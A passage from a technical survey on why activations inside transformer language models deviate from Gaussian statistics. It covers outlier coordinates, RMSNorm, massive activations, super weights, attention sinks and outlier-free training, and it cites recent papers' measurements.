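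A term with variance $\sigma_j^2$ and excess kurtosis $k_j$ has fourth cumulant $k_j\sigma_j^4$. Dividing the total by the squared variance of the sum gives

$$\text{excess kurtosis of the sum} = \frac{\sum_j k_j\,\sigma_j^4}{\big(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\big)^2} = \sum_j p_j^2\,k_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

A neuron's weights affect only the shares $p_j$, because multiplying a variable by a constant does not change its excess kurtosis. If every term has the same excess kurtosis $k$, the result is $k$ divided by the effective number of terms,

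$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2},$$

which ranges from 1, when a single term supplies all the variance, to $n$, when all $n$ terms supply equal shares.

Moderately heavy tails in the individual terms are therefore harmless if the terms are independent and contribute equally to the variance. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that values inside the blocks of Llama 3 8B roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 3. The sum of 4,096 independent Laplace terms with equal variance has an excess kurtosis of only 0.0007.

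### Three sums of 4,096 coordinates

Consider a neuron that gives equal weight to 4,096 independent coordinates, one of which is an outlier.

Suppose the outlier has 100 times the standard deviation of each other coordinate. Its variance is 10,000 times theirs, so its share of the total variance is $10{,}000/14{,}095$, or 71%, and the effective number of terms is about 2. The sum's excess kurtosis is about half the outlier's, so it is about 1.5 if the outlier has a Laplace distribution and about $-1$ if the outlier switches between two equally likely values. Averaging can't be relied on to make the sum close to Gaussian when one term dominates, but the sum is still exactly Gaussian if the outlier and the other coordinates all are.

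If the outlier equals 1,000 on every token, it shifts the mean of the sum, but the shape of the sum's distribution depends only on the other 4,095 coordinates.

Finally, let the outlier equal 1,000 on one token in 2,048 and zero on the rest, while the other coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1. Pooled over tokens, its variance is

$$1{,}000^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2048}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2048}\right) \approx 488,$$

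which is 10.6% of the total of 4,583. A variable that takes one value with probability $q$ and zero otherwise has an excess kurtosis of $\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 6$, here 2,043. The Gaussian coordinates contribute nothing, so the excess kurtosis of the sum is $0.1065^2 \times 2{,}043 \approx 23$.

| Outlier | Its share of the variance | Effective number of terms | Excess kurtosis of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
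| 100 times the usual standard deviation, Gaussian | 71% | 2 | 0 |
| 100 times the usual standard deviation, Laplace | 71% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always 1,000 | 0% | 4,095 | 0 |
| 1,000 on one token in 2,048 | 11% | 87 | 23 |

The rare outlier makes the sum by far the least Gaussian, although it leaves many more effective terms than the dominant one. When $q$ is small, a value that occurs with probability $q$ and contributes a share $p$ of the variance adds about $p^2/q$ to the excess kurtosis, so it starts to matter as $p$ approaches $\sqrt{q}$. For example, a value that occurs on one token in 2,048 needs only about 2% of the variance to add 1 to the excess kurtosis.

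*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as concentrated at a single token position and largely unchanged across inputs. They therefore resemble the constant outlier when we look only at that position, and the rare outlier when we pool all positions.

Measurements during training suggest that the effective number of terms can become very small. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, describe a layer's output as a sum with one term per coordinate and measure how uneven the coordinates are. If $r_j$ is the root mean square of coordinate $j$ over inputs, and $d$ is the number of coordinates, their measure is

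$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_j r_j^4}{\big(\tfrac1d\sum_j r_j^2\big)^2} .$$

They call this a kurtosis, but it describes the spread of sizes across coordinates, not the tails of any one coordinate. For an equally weighted sum, it equals $d/n_{\text{eff}}$ with variances replaced by mean squares. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it rose above 1,000 during training, which means fewer than five effective terms if the layer is narrower than 5,000 coordinates. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, 768 coordinates wide, it averaged 25.6 across layers after training, or about 30 effective terms.

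This score could have been misleading because it uses mean squares. A coordinate that always equals 1,000, among 4,095 others of size 1, would produce a score of 4,063 out of a possible 4,096 without affecting the shape of any sum. But He and colleagues also computed the score after subtracting each coordinate's mean and found no qualitative difference, so the coordinates in their models differ greatly in variance as well as in size. They pooled inputs from different positions in the text, so a value that is large only on the first token adds to its coordinate's variance.

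### What RMSNorm changes

A neuron receives the residual stream only after RMSNorm has rescaled it, and this changes the result for the rare outlier. Take the vector of a token on which it equals 1,000 and treat the other 4,095 coordinates as having size 1. The root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000^2 + 4{,}095}{4{,}096}} \approx 15.7,$$

so the large value becomes about 64 and the others about 0.06. However large the outlier was, it could not have ended up above 64. As *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* proves, no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt d$ after RMSNorm, before the learned constants apply.

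On ordinary tokens, RMSNorm leaves the vector almost unchanged, and the equally weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 64. On the spike token, the sum after RMSNorm is also about 64, only one standard deviation from the mean, so the excess kurtosis of 23 disappears. To bring it back, the neuron would have to weight the outlier about 16 times as heavily as each other coordinate.

Whether a trained model has such weights depends on the outlier. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied residual sinks, which are coordinates that are persistently large on most tokens. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, most of the constants that RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by were close to 1, but the constant for the residual sink was as low as 0.004. That would turn a value of 64 into 0.26. In the example of a coordinate with 100 times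 the usual standard deviation, it would cut the 71% share to less than 0.01%. An equally weighted sum can therefore greatly overstate an outlier dimension's direct contribution.

Massive activations on spike tokens have a stronger direct effect in at least one place, the attention keys. An attention head computes a key for each token and compares it with other tokens' queries to determine how much those tokens attend to it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the keys of spike tokens depend almost entirely on the few massive coordinates and barely change from one text to another.

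The two types of outlier can occupy the same coordinate. Sun and colleagues found no overlap in LLaMA2, but Qiu and colleagues found one coordinate in Qwen3-235B-A22B that exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens.

### How a shared divisor makes coordinates dependent

RMSNorm also makes the coordinates dependent, because it scales them so that their squares add up to exactly $d$. If one is very large, the rest must be small. This effect is negligible when the coordinates are independent and similar in size before normalization. For 4,096 such Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, the correlation between any two squares after normalization is $-1/4{,}095$. But when one coordinate is an outlier, its value can change the scale of all the others.

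Suppose one coordinate equals 100 on half of all tokens and zero on the other half, and the other 4,095 are independent Gaussians with variance 1. When the outlier is zero, the divisor is about 1. When it is 100, the divisor is about 1.86, and the variance of every other coordinate falls to 0.29. Now take a neuron whose weight on the outlier is zero. Its pre-activation is an equal mixture of two Gaussians whose variances are in the ratio 1 to 0.29, which gives an excess kurtosis of

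$$\frac{3 \times 0.355^2}{0.645^2} \approx 0.9 .$$

The neuron's own inputs were independent Gaussians before RMSNorm, and they are still uncorrelated after it, but the shared divisor now makes them all grow and shrink together. Adding more coordinates does not remove this effect if the outlier grows enough to keep the same influence on the divisor. Random attention scores have the same effect on the output of an attention layer.

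Qiu and colleagues present evidence that models use outliers for this rescaling. They trained 2-billion-parameter models that replaced RMSNorm with a function applied to each coordinate separately, so no coordinate could rescale another. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, and performance got considerably worse. Together with the tiny constants for residual sinks, this suggests that such outliers matter more through the divisor than through their own terms. They make a sum non-Gaussian only to the extent that the divisor varies between tokens, because a constant divisor only changes the sum's scale.

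The central limit theorem can hold for dependent terms. Wolinski and Arbel point out that Matthews and colleagues proved a Gaussian limit for random networks, whose neurons are dependent at finite width, by using the fact that the neurons are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For exchangeable terms, the limit requires both the terms and their squares to become uncorrelated, and a varying shared divisor keeps the squares correlated. Trained neurons are also not exchangeable over inputs, because each one responds to different things.

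### Many weakly correlated terms

A sum can also fail to be Gaussian when no coordinate is large. Thousands of neurons may respond slightly to the same property of a text, such as its language or whether it is computer code. If $n$ terms each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} X_j\Big) = n\sigma^2\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

For 4,096 terms, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 42 times what it would be under independence.

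Covariance propagation includes this correlation and gets the variance right. It can still get the shape badly wrong. Write each term as

$$X_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_j ,$$

where $F$ is the shared feature, the $\varepsilon_j$ are independent Gaussians, and all of them have mean zero and variance 1. The feature supplies only a share $\rho$ of each term's variance, but its share of the variance of the sum is

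$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which is 98% in this example. If the feature is present on one token in 100, $F$ has an excess kurtosis of 95. Each individual term then has an excess kurtosis of less than 0.01 and would pass for Gaussian in any histogram. The sum has an excess kurtosis of about 91.

The 4,096 terms have equal variance shares, so a calculation that ignored their correlation would give 4,096 effective terms. The effective number of terms is useful only when the terms are independent, and here the sum consists almost entirely of one variable, $F$.

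With random positive and negative weights, most of the contributions from $F$ cancel, and the feature supplies on average only about 1% of the variance of the sum, so the sum's excess kurtosis usually stays close to zero. But a neuron that has learned to detect the feature has weights that are aligned with it, so its pre-activation is much closer to the plain sum.

The same failure can appear as one dominant coordinate or as many correlated ones, depending on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the residual stream so that the outlier of 1,000 spreads evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate receives about $\pm 15.6$ on the spike tokens. No coordinate stands out any longer, but every pair now has a correlation of about $\pm 0.11$. Rotating the neuron's weights in the same way leaves its weighted sum unchanged, so the excess kurtosis is still 23. Engineers use such rotations because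 they can make activations easier to round to 8-bit integers, but the rotations don't make the sums any more Gaussian.

He and colleagues derive an identity that links uneven coordinates to correlated ones. Scale the activations so that their average square is 1. Let $c_{ij}$ be the average product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ over inputs, and let $S$ be the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs, where similarity is the inner product of their vectors divided by $d$. Then

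$$\mathrm{Kurt} + \frac1d\sum_{i\neq j} c_{ij}^2 = d\,S .$$

If a layer gives similar vectors for different inputs, the right-hand side is large, so the coordinates must be very uneven in size, strongly related to one another, or both. In He and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model, the average similarity in the layer with the most extreme outliers peaked above 0.8, which makes $S$ at least 0.64. The left-hand side was then at least 64% of $d$, where $d$ is the largest value that $\mathrm{Kurt}$ alone can take. Unevenness and similarity rose and fell together during training. The identity does not require this, and He and colleagues note that correlations between coordinates could have accounted for the increase in similarity instead.

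Direct evidence of many correlated coordinates without a dominant one is weaker. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Larger models had a lower effective rank relative to layer width. Correlated neurons would produce this, but so would a few coordinates with very large variance. Li and Subramani found that very few directions account for 90% of the variance in the middle layers of several models, but those layers also contained large outliers, which could also explain the result.

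### Terms that are mostly zero

In a feed-forward block that uses ReLU or its square, most neurons output exactly zero on most tokens. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 93% of the feed-forward activations in Nvidia's open model Nemotron-H 8B were zero, and the figure hardly varied between batches of text. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, training raised the share of zero terms in these sums from about 50% to 82%.

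A sum of activations this sparse can still be Gaussian. If each of 4,096 independent neurons outputs 1 on 7% of tokens and zero otherwise, about 287 are active on a given token. The excess kurtosis is about 9 for one neuron and 0.002 for the equally weighted sum.

If each neuron is instead active on one token in 2,048, only two of the 4,096 neurons are active on average, and the sum almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution. It equals zero on about 13.5% of tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 0.5. A wider layer would not help if each neuron became active proportionally less often, because the standard deviation of the sum would stay at about 1.4 and a single active neuron would still move the sum by 1. The Lindeberg condition therefore fails even though every neuron has the same share of the variance.

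The average share of zeros is therefore less informative than how activity and weight are distributed across neurons. An average of 93% could come from a layer where every neuron is active on 7% of tokens, or from one where some neurons are active on half of all tokens and others on one in 10,000. By the $p^2/q$ rule, a neuron active on one token in 10,000 raises the excess kurtosis of a sum by 1 if it contributes 1% of the sum's variance.

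Models with gated feed-forward blocks rarely produce exact zeros, because their nonlinear functions are smooth, but many of their activations are close to zero. Szatkowski and colleagues deleted the smallest activations in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and measured how many they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy. They could generally delete more from larger models, and the most from the products inside the gated blocks. This suggests that a minority of terms contributes most of the sum for a given token, though these terms may differ between tokens.

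### Infinite variance

The most extreme failure would occur if individual terms had infinite variance. Suppose the probability that a term exceeds $x$ in magnitude falls off like the power law $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 2, the variance is finite and the ordinary theorem applies to independent terms with a common distribution. If $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite. The sum of $n$ such terms, suitably centered and divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$, then approaches a stable law, a distribution that has the same power-law tails as the terms themselves. Far out in the tail, the sum is large because one term is large:

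$$P\big(|X_1+\dots+X_n| > x\big) \approx n\,P\big(|X_1| > x\big).$$

Widening the layer would not thin these tails. For the Cauchy distribution, where $\alpha = 1$, the average of a million draws has the same distribution as one draw.

Infinite variance is an idealisation, because a finite network with a limited vocabulary and text length has finitely many possible inputs, so every activation has a maximum. *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) similarly notes that normalised activations have finite second moments for any data distribution, provided the learned constants are finite. It therefore treats infinite variance as a boundary case, but adds that outliers can still appear after later operations.

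Two findings suggest that activations don't behave like a power law with infinite variance over the whole range that matters, although a high enough maximum would in principle allow it. The t-distributions that Dotzel and colleagues fitted to the activations of OPT-1B and two BLOOM models have finite variance. And when Chen and colleagues compared random subsets of their texts, the largest activations varied by about 10% at most. With infinite variance, they would typically differ by a factor of two or more. A few nearly fixed values on special tokens explain this small variation much better than a power law does.

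RMSNorm bounds each pre-activation, but the bound is too loose to limit the tails usefully. After RMSNorm and before the learned constants are applied, a vector in a model 4,096 wide has length 64, so a pre-activation can be as large as 64 times the length of the neuron's weight vector. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, the pre-activation's standard deviation equals the length of the weight vector. The bound then allows values 64 standard deviations from the mean and an excess kurtosis of nearly 4,093.

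### Why a good fit near the center says little about the far tails

The Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, gives an explicit bound on the error of the Gaussian approximation. For $n$ independent terms with the same distribution, mean zero, standard deviation $\sigma$ and average cubed magnitude $\tau$, the cumulative distribution $F_n$ of the standardised sum satisfies

$$\big|F_n(x) - \Phi(x)\big| \le \frac{0.4748\,\tau}{\sigma^3\sqrt n} \quad \text{for every } x .$$

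For a sum of 4,096 Laplace terms, $\tau/\sigma^3$ is 2.12 and the bound is 0.016. The Gaussian model's probability that the sum falls below any given value is therefore within 1.6 percentage points of the true probability, which is very accurate near the center.

At six standard deviations, the Gaussian tail probability is about $10^{-9}$, so an error of 0.016 would be 16 million times larger than the probability itself. Reducing the bound to $10^{-9}$ would take about $10^{18}$ terms. A refined version of the theorem has a bound that shrinks as $x$ moves away from the center, but at six standard deviations that bound is still 0.005.

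The actual error in this example is much smaller than either bound. For even, independent Laplace terms, the Gaussian estimate at six standard deviations is about 4% too low. But that calculation assumes that the terms' full distribution is known and that they are exactly independent, and neither can be confirmed from a histogram of the sum.

A histogram can be badly misleading when an outlier is rare. Before RMSNorm, the sum had a standard deviation of 64 on ordinary tokens and was shifted up by 1,000 on one token in 2,048. Its cumulative distribution never differs by more than 0.05 percentage points from that of a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 64, which is well within the Berry–Esseen bound for 4,096 well-behaved terms. Yet the probability that the sum exceeds 1,000 is about one in 4,100, while the Gaussian gives less than $10^{-54}$.

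## How does a transformer block produce a massive activation?

A feed-forward block near the start of the network usually writes a massive activation in a single step. The residual stream carries the value almost unchanged through the middle of the network, until a late block cancels it by adding nearly the opposite value. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces this sequence in Llama and Qwen models. It calls the blocks that write the value "step-up blocks" and those that cancel it "step-down blocks".

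Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each made of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, for a total of 64 blocks. Block 4, in layer 2, writes the massive activations, and block 62 cancels them. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers and 72 blocks. Block 14, in layer 7, writes its massive activations, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. All five of these blocks are feed-forward blocks, although attention blocks help cancel massive activations in some other models.

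The blocks in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates.

### A feed-forward block that squares its input

Llama and Qwen models use a gated feed-forward block called SwiGLU. If $x$ is the token's vector after RMSNorm, the block computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

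where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$.

Suppose that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ for hidden neuron $i$, and let $D_{ki}$ be the weight from that neuron to output coordinate $k$. Then

$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^{\top}U_k\,x, \qquad U_k=\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^{\top}.$$

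Replacing $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k+U_k^{\top})$ gives the same result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, so

$$F(x)_k \approx x^{\top}S_k\,x = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot x)^2 .$$

For most output coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the coordinates of Llama 2 7B that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which leaves

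$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2 .$$

RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$ (the learned constants can be folded into the weight matrices). If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, then $s\cdot x = \sqrt d\,\cos\theta$ and

$$(s\cdot x)^2 = d\cos^2\theta .$$

These squares sum to $d$ over a full set of $d$ perpendicular directions, so they average 1. A vector with no particular relation to $s$ therefore produces an output of about $\lambda$. With $d = 4{,}096$, a vector at 60 degrees to $s$ produces $1{,}024\,\lambda$, and one pointing along $s$ produces $4{,}096\,\lambda$.

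The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden neurons. Their weights to the affected coordinates are unusually large, and their rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel, so each neuron multiplies two nearly equal numbers.

The affected coordinates also share nearly the same direction $s$, so they spike together, in ratios determined by their eigenvalues. This would explain why the two massive activations in each LLaMA2 model have almost identical relative spreads, since both are fixed multiples of $(s\cdot x)^2$.

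### How far the approximation holds

The assumption about SiLU was close to accurate in only one of the six models that Mao and colleagues tested, Llama 2 7B. They compared the gate's values before and after SiLU on the first token. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two sets of values and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. The cosine and ratio were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama 2 7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B.

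The squaring survives in a weaker form. Mao and colleagues let a single input coordinate $x_i$ grow while the others stay fixed. Eventually SiLU passes on the gates with a positive weight on that coordinate and shuts off those with a negative weight. The output then approaches

$$F(x) \approx x_i^2 \sum_{j:\,W^{\text{gate}}_{ji}>0} W^{\text{gate}}_{ji}\,W^{\text{up}}_{ji}\;w_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ for hidden neuron $j$. This needs only a few of the gates to stay open, which is compatible with a poor match across all of them.

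In Llama 3.2 1B, the decisive input is coordinate 894. It averages about 8.8 on the first token, and in one example it lay between −0.8 and 1.1 on the other tokens. One of the block's 8,192 hidden neurons accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in the sum. The massive activations reach about 400, so the output is roughly $400/8.8^2 \approx 5$ times the square of the input. A token with a value of 1 at coordinate 894 would therefore get an output of only about 5.

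Mao and colleagues also fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. A large input value therefore produces a massive activation only if it lies at a coordinate the weights amplify. The other five models work similarly, with two or three hidden neurons sharing the role.

Massive activations don't require gating. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in feed-forward blocks without gates, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's massive activations to the first position's encoding after it passes through the first feed-forward block. The quadratic formula is therefore good evidence about how gated models amplify a token, but weaker evidence about why massive activations exist.

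### Thousands of terms that act as one

Each output coordinate of a feed-forward block is a sum over the block's hidden neurons, and each block in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of them. If the neurons contributed equally weighted squares of independent Gaussians, the sum would have an excess kurtosis of $12/11{,}008$, or about 0.001. In a spike coordinate, the main contributions are all multiples of the same number, $(s\cdot x)^2$. Adding them gives a larger multiple of that number, so the addition does not reduce the kurtosis.

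The following argument about the shape of the distribution is inferred from the mechanism, not measured. If $s\cdot x$ were exactly Gaussian across tokens with mean zero, its square would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has an excess kurtosis of 12 however many hidden neurons the block has. If SiLU sets the gate to zero whenever $s\cdot x$ is negative, the output is zero half the time and the excess kurtosis rises to about 22. A Gaussian model could therefore describe every pre-activation in the block correctly and still be badly wrong about the block's output.

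Squaring a Gaussian is still not enough to produce a massive activation. For the square to reach 1,000 times its median, $s\cdot x$ would have to be more than 21 standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about $10^{-100}$. Spike tokens must therefore already differ from other tokens along the direction $s$ before the block amplifies them.

*Mind the Spike* (2026) measured this difference in models that process images and text. Just before the step-up block, the median cosine between the future spike token and the trigger direction ranged from 0.08 to 0.62 across models, while 99% of other tokens had cosines below 0.05. After squaring, the ratio of 0.62 to 0.05 becomes about 150, but the ratio of 0.08 to 0.05 becomes only 2.6, so the direction separates spike tokens much less clearly in some models. The paper also describes adversarial images that create spikes.

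### Why the first token?

The first token can attend only to itself, so every attention head gives it a weight of 1. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, whatever text follows. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that training has shaped this function to push the first token towards $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens become spike tokens when placed first, and the share is above 98% in all seven models tested. The exceptions are mainly rare characters whose vectors hardly changed during training.

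Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simple model of what distinguishes this position. Later tokens average vectors from several tokens, and averaging cancels whatever those vectors do not share. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with some common direction, and are otherwise random. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the average is

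$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The first token has $\sum_i p_i^2 = 1$, so its output keeps its full length. With $c = 0.5$ and equal attention to 16 tokens, the length falls to about 0.54. The measured decline is smaller. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64.

Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into an attention sink. This supports the idea that isolation matters more than the token's identity. Periods and line breaks seem to be isolated in a similar way, since they attend mostly to themselves in several early attention heads.

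Some models rely on the beginning-of-text marker rather than on position. Removing the marker reduced the share of attention heads with a sink at the first position from 87% to 2% in Mistral 7B v0.3, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding attention window, which often excludes the first token during training.

### One layer or one weight?

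*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model and gives RMSNorm a larger role. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token has large values in the coordinates where RMSNorm's learned constants are also large, so its vector is longer than those of other tokens when it enters the feed-forward block. When Shi and colleagues removed this RMSNorm, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still appeared in intermediate layers but faded later. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation, while RMSNorm sets its scale.

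This is largely compatible with the quadratic account, which includes the same learned constants in the matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Whether one attributes the amplification to RMSNorm or to those matrices depends partly on where one counts the constants.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, narrow the origin further, to between one and six individual weights per model. A super weight is an entry $D_{ki}$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ that multiplies an unusually large hidden value, so this one product dominates the sum for coordinate $k$. In the original Llama 7B, setting a single super weight to zero reduced the massive activation by 75%. It also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other large weights lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

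The super weight of Llama 2 7B belongs to hidden neuron 7890, which is also one of the two neurons that Mao and colleagues identified from the quadratic formula. Two quite different methods thus lead to the same place. The layers also mostly agree (counting from 1):

| Model | *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
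| Llama 2 7B | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 and 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 6 | – | 2 (in a DeepSeek model based on it) |

Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, so "a single layer" is a slight simplification. The conflict over Llama 3.1 8B is more serious, since Peng and colleagues also found that its first token takes on a fixed direction within two layers. The detection method may explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues look for the layer where the token's size jumps, but in this model they find that its size after RMSNorm keeps growing in later layers.

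Shi and colleagues also do not explain why the first token has massive activations again in the last two layers. The step-down blocks of Qwen3 8B are in its last two layers, so these activations may well be the cancelling updates, which look as large as the original updates when only their length is plotted.

A super weight also does more than produce a massive activation. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight affects the same coordinate on every token, so some of the loss presumably comes from ordinary tokens.

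In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. In five other models, they removed weights chosen only by size, with no measurable effect. Weight size alone therefore can't identify super weights, because their influence depends on the hidden values they multiply.

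### From massive activation to attention sink

After RMSNorm, all but the massive coordinates of a spike token's vector are close to zero. The ratios between the massive coordinates are nearly the same across spike tokens, so the tokens end up with almost the same vector. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between spike tokens varies before the step-up block and is close to 1 after it.

An attention head computes a nearly constant key from this vector, and that key is usually confined to one or two of the head's 128 dimensions. Because attention weights sum to one, the head must assign them somewhere even when no token is relevant. If its queries generally point closer to the constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, the spike token becomes the default target, called an attention sink.

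Mao and colleagues tested the connection in Llama 3.2 1B by changing coordinate 894 of the first token just before the step-up block. With the original value, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. When they made the value negative enough, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to 46%. The remaining share is hard to interpret because the first token can attend only to itself and early tokens have few alternatives. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would give the first token 29%. Massive activations can produce a sink but aren't required for one, since models trained with other forms of normalisation can have sinks without them.

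Su and colleagues observed the whole process over just two layers in a hybrid model with 1.3 billion parameters. Layer 11 wrote a large value at one coordinate of a token's hidden state. Layer 12, a full-attention layer, used that token as a sink and then cancelled most of the value with an update of opposite sign.

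## Do activations become Gaussian when outliers are prevented?

Preventing outliers can make a histogram of activations look almost exactly Gaussian. It is much less clear whether it also makes the weighted sums inside the network Gaussian, which covariance propagation requires. Researchers have reduced outliers by removing residual connections, changing the optimiser, and changing normalisation or attention, often with little loss in performance. Most of these experiments measured how large the outliers were, and few examined the shape of the distribution.

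### Removing the residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which creates the residual stream. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with and without these connections. In a residual-free model, each block's output replaces the token's vector.

Ji and colleagues explain the expected difference with two lemmas. The first applies the earlier formula for the kurtosis of a sum to the outputs of a block's neurons. If $d$ independent terms have equal variance, the same excess kurtosis $\gamma$ and weights of equal magnitude, their weighted sum has excess kurtosis $\gamma/d$. For a Gaussian input, the output of the GELU function used in these models has excess kurtosis of about 3, so an equally weighted sum over 3,072 neurons has excess kurtosis of about 0.001. In each block, GELU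 creates some non-Gaussianity, and the weighted sum that follows removes nearly all of it.

The second lemma adds the residual connection. Each coordinate $x_j$ now passes straight through, and the block adds a random mixture of all the coordinates to it. For large $d$, the exact formula that Ji and colleagues derive reduces to

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{\gamma_{\text{old}}}{(1+m)^2},$$

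where $m$ is the average square of the nonlinear function's output. Width has dropped out of the formula, so a wider layer no longer helps. With GELU, $m$ is about 0.43 and an excess kurtosis of 100 falls to about 49.

This explains why heavy tails last longer in a residual stream, but not why they grow. Ji and colleagues write that residual addition can amplify non-Gaussianity, yet under the lemma's assumptions each block roughly halves the excess kurtosis. The growth must come from something the lemma leaves out, such as trained weights that write large values to a few coordinates.

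Both lemmas also assume that the coordinates are independent, so they cannot be used as evidence for independence. Ji and colleagues call the assumption an approximation, because normalisation itself makes coordinates dependent.

The main experiments used models with 24 layers, 194 million parameters and a width of 768, trained on about 13 billion tokens. Residual-free models are hard to train, so Ji and colleagues also changed three other things. They started from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors. They made attention less sharp in deeper layers. And they replaced AdamW, the usual optimiser, with KL Shampoo, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of one weight at a time. To separate these changes from the architecture, they applied them to models with residual connections too:

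| Residual connections | Optimiser | Initial weights | Attention scaling | Mean excess kurtosis, step 12,000 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | AdamW | Default | No | 3,204 | 23,142 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Default | No | 56 | 186 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | No | 39 | 114 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 40 | 115 |
| No | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 0.02 | 0.01 |

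The last two rows differ only in the residual connections, so they are good evidence that removing the connections matters. Replacing the AdamW optimiser also had a very large effect, cutting the final figure by a factor of about 124. Orthogonal weights reduced it by a further 40%, and the attention scaling made almost no difference.

Residual-free models hardly learn with ordinary training, so it is unclear whether their activations would stay Gaussian under it. With default initial weights, the training loss stayed near 7.4 at every learning rate tried. With orthogonal weights and AdamW, it fell only to 6.48 by step 20,000, compared with 2.67 for the full recipe. Each result comes from a single training run.

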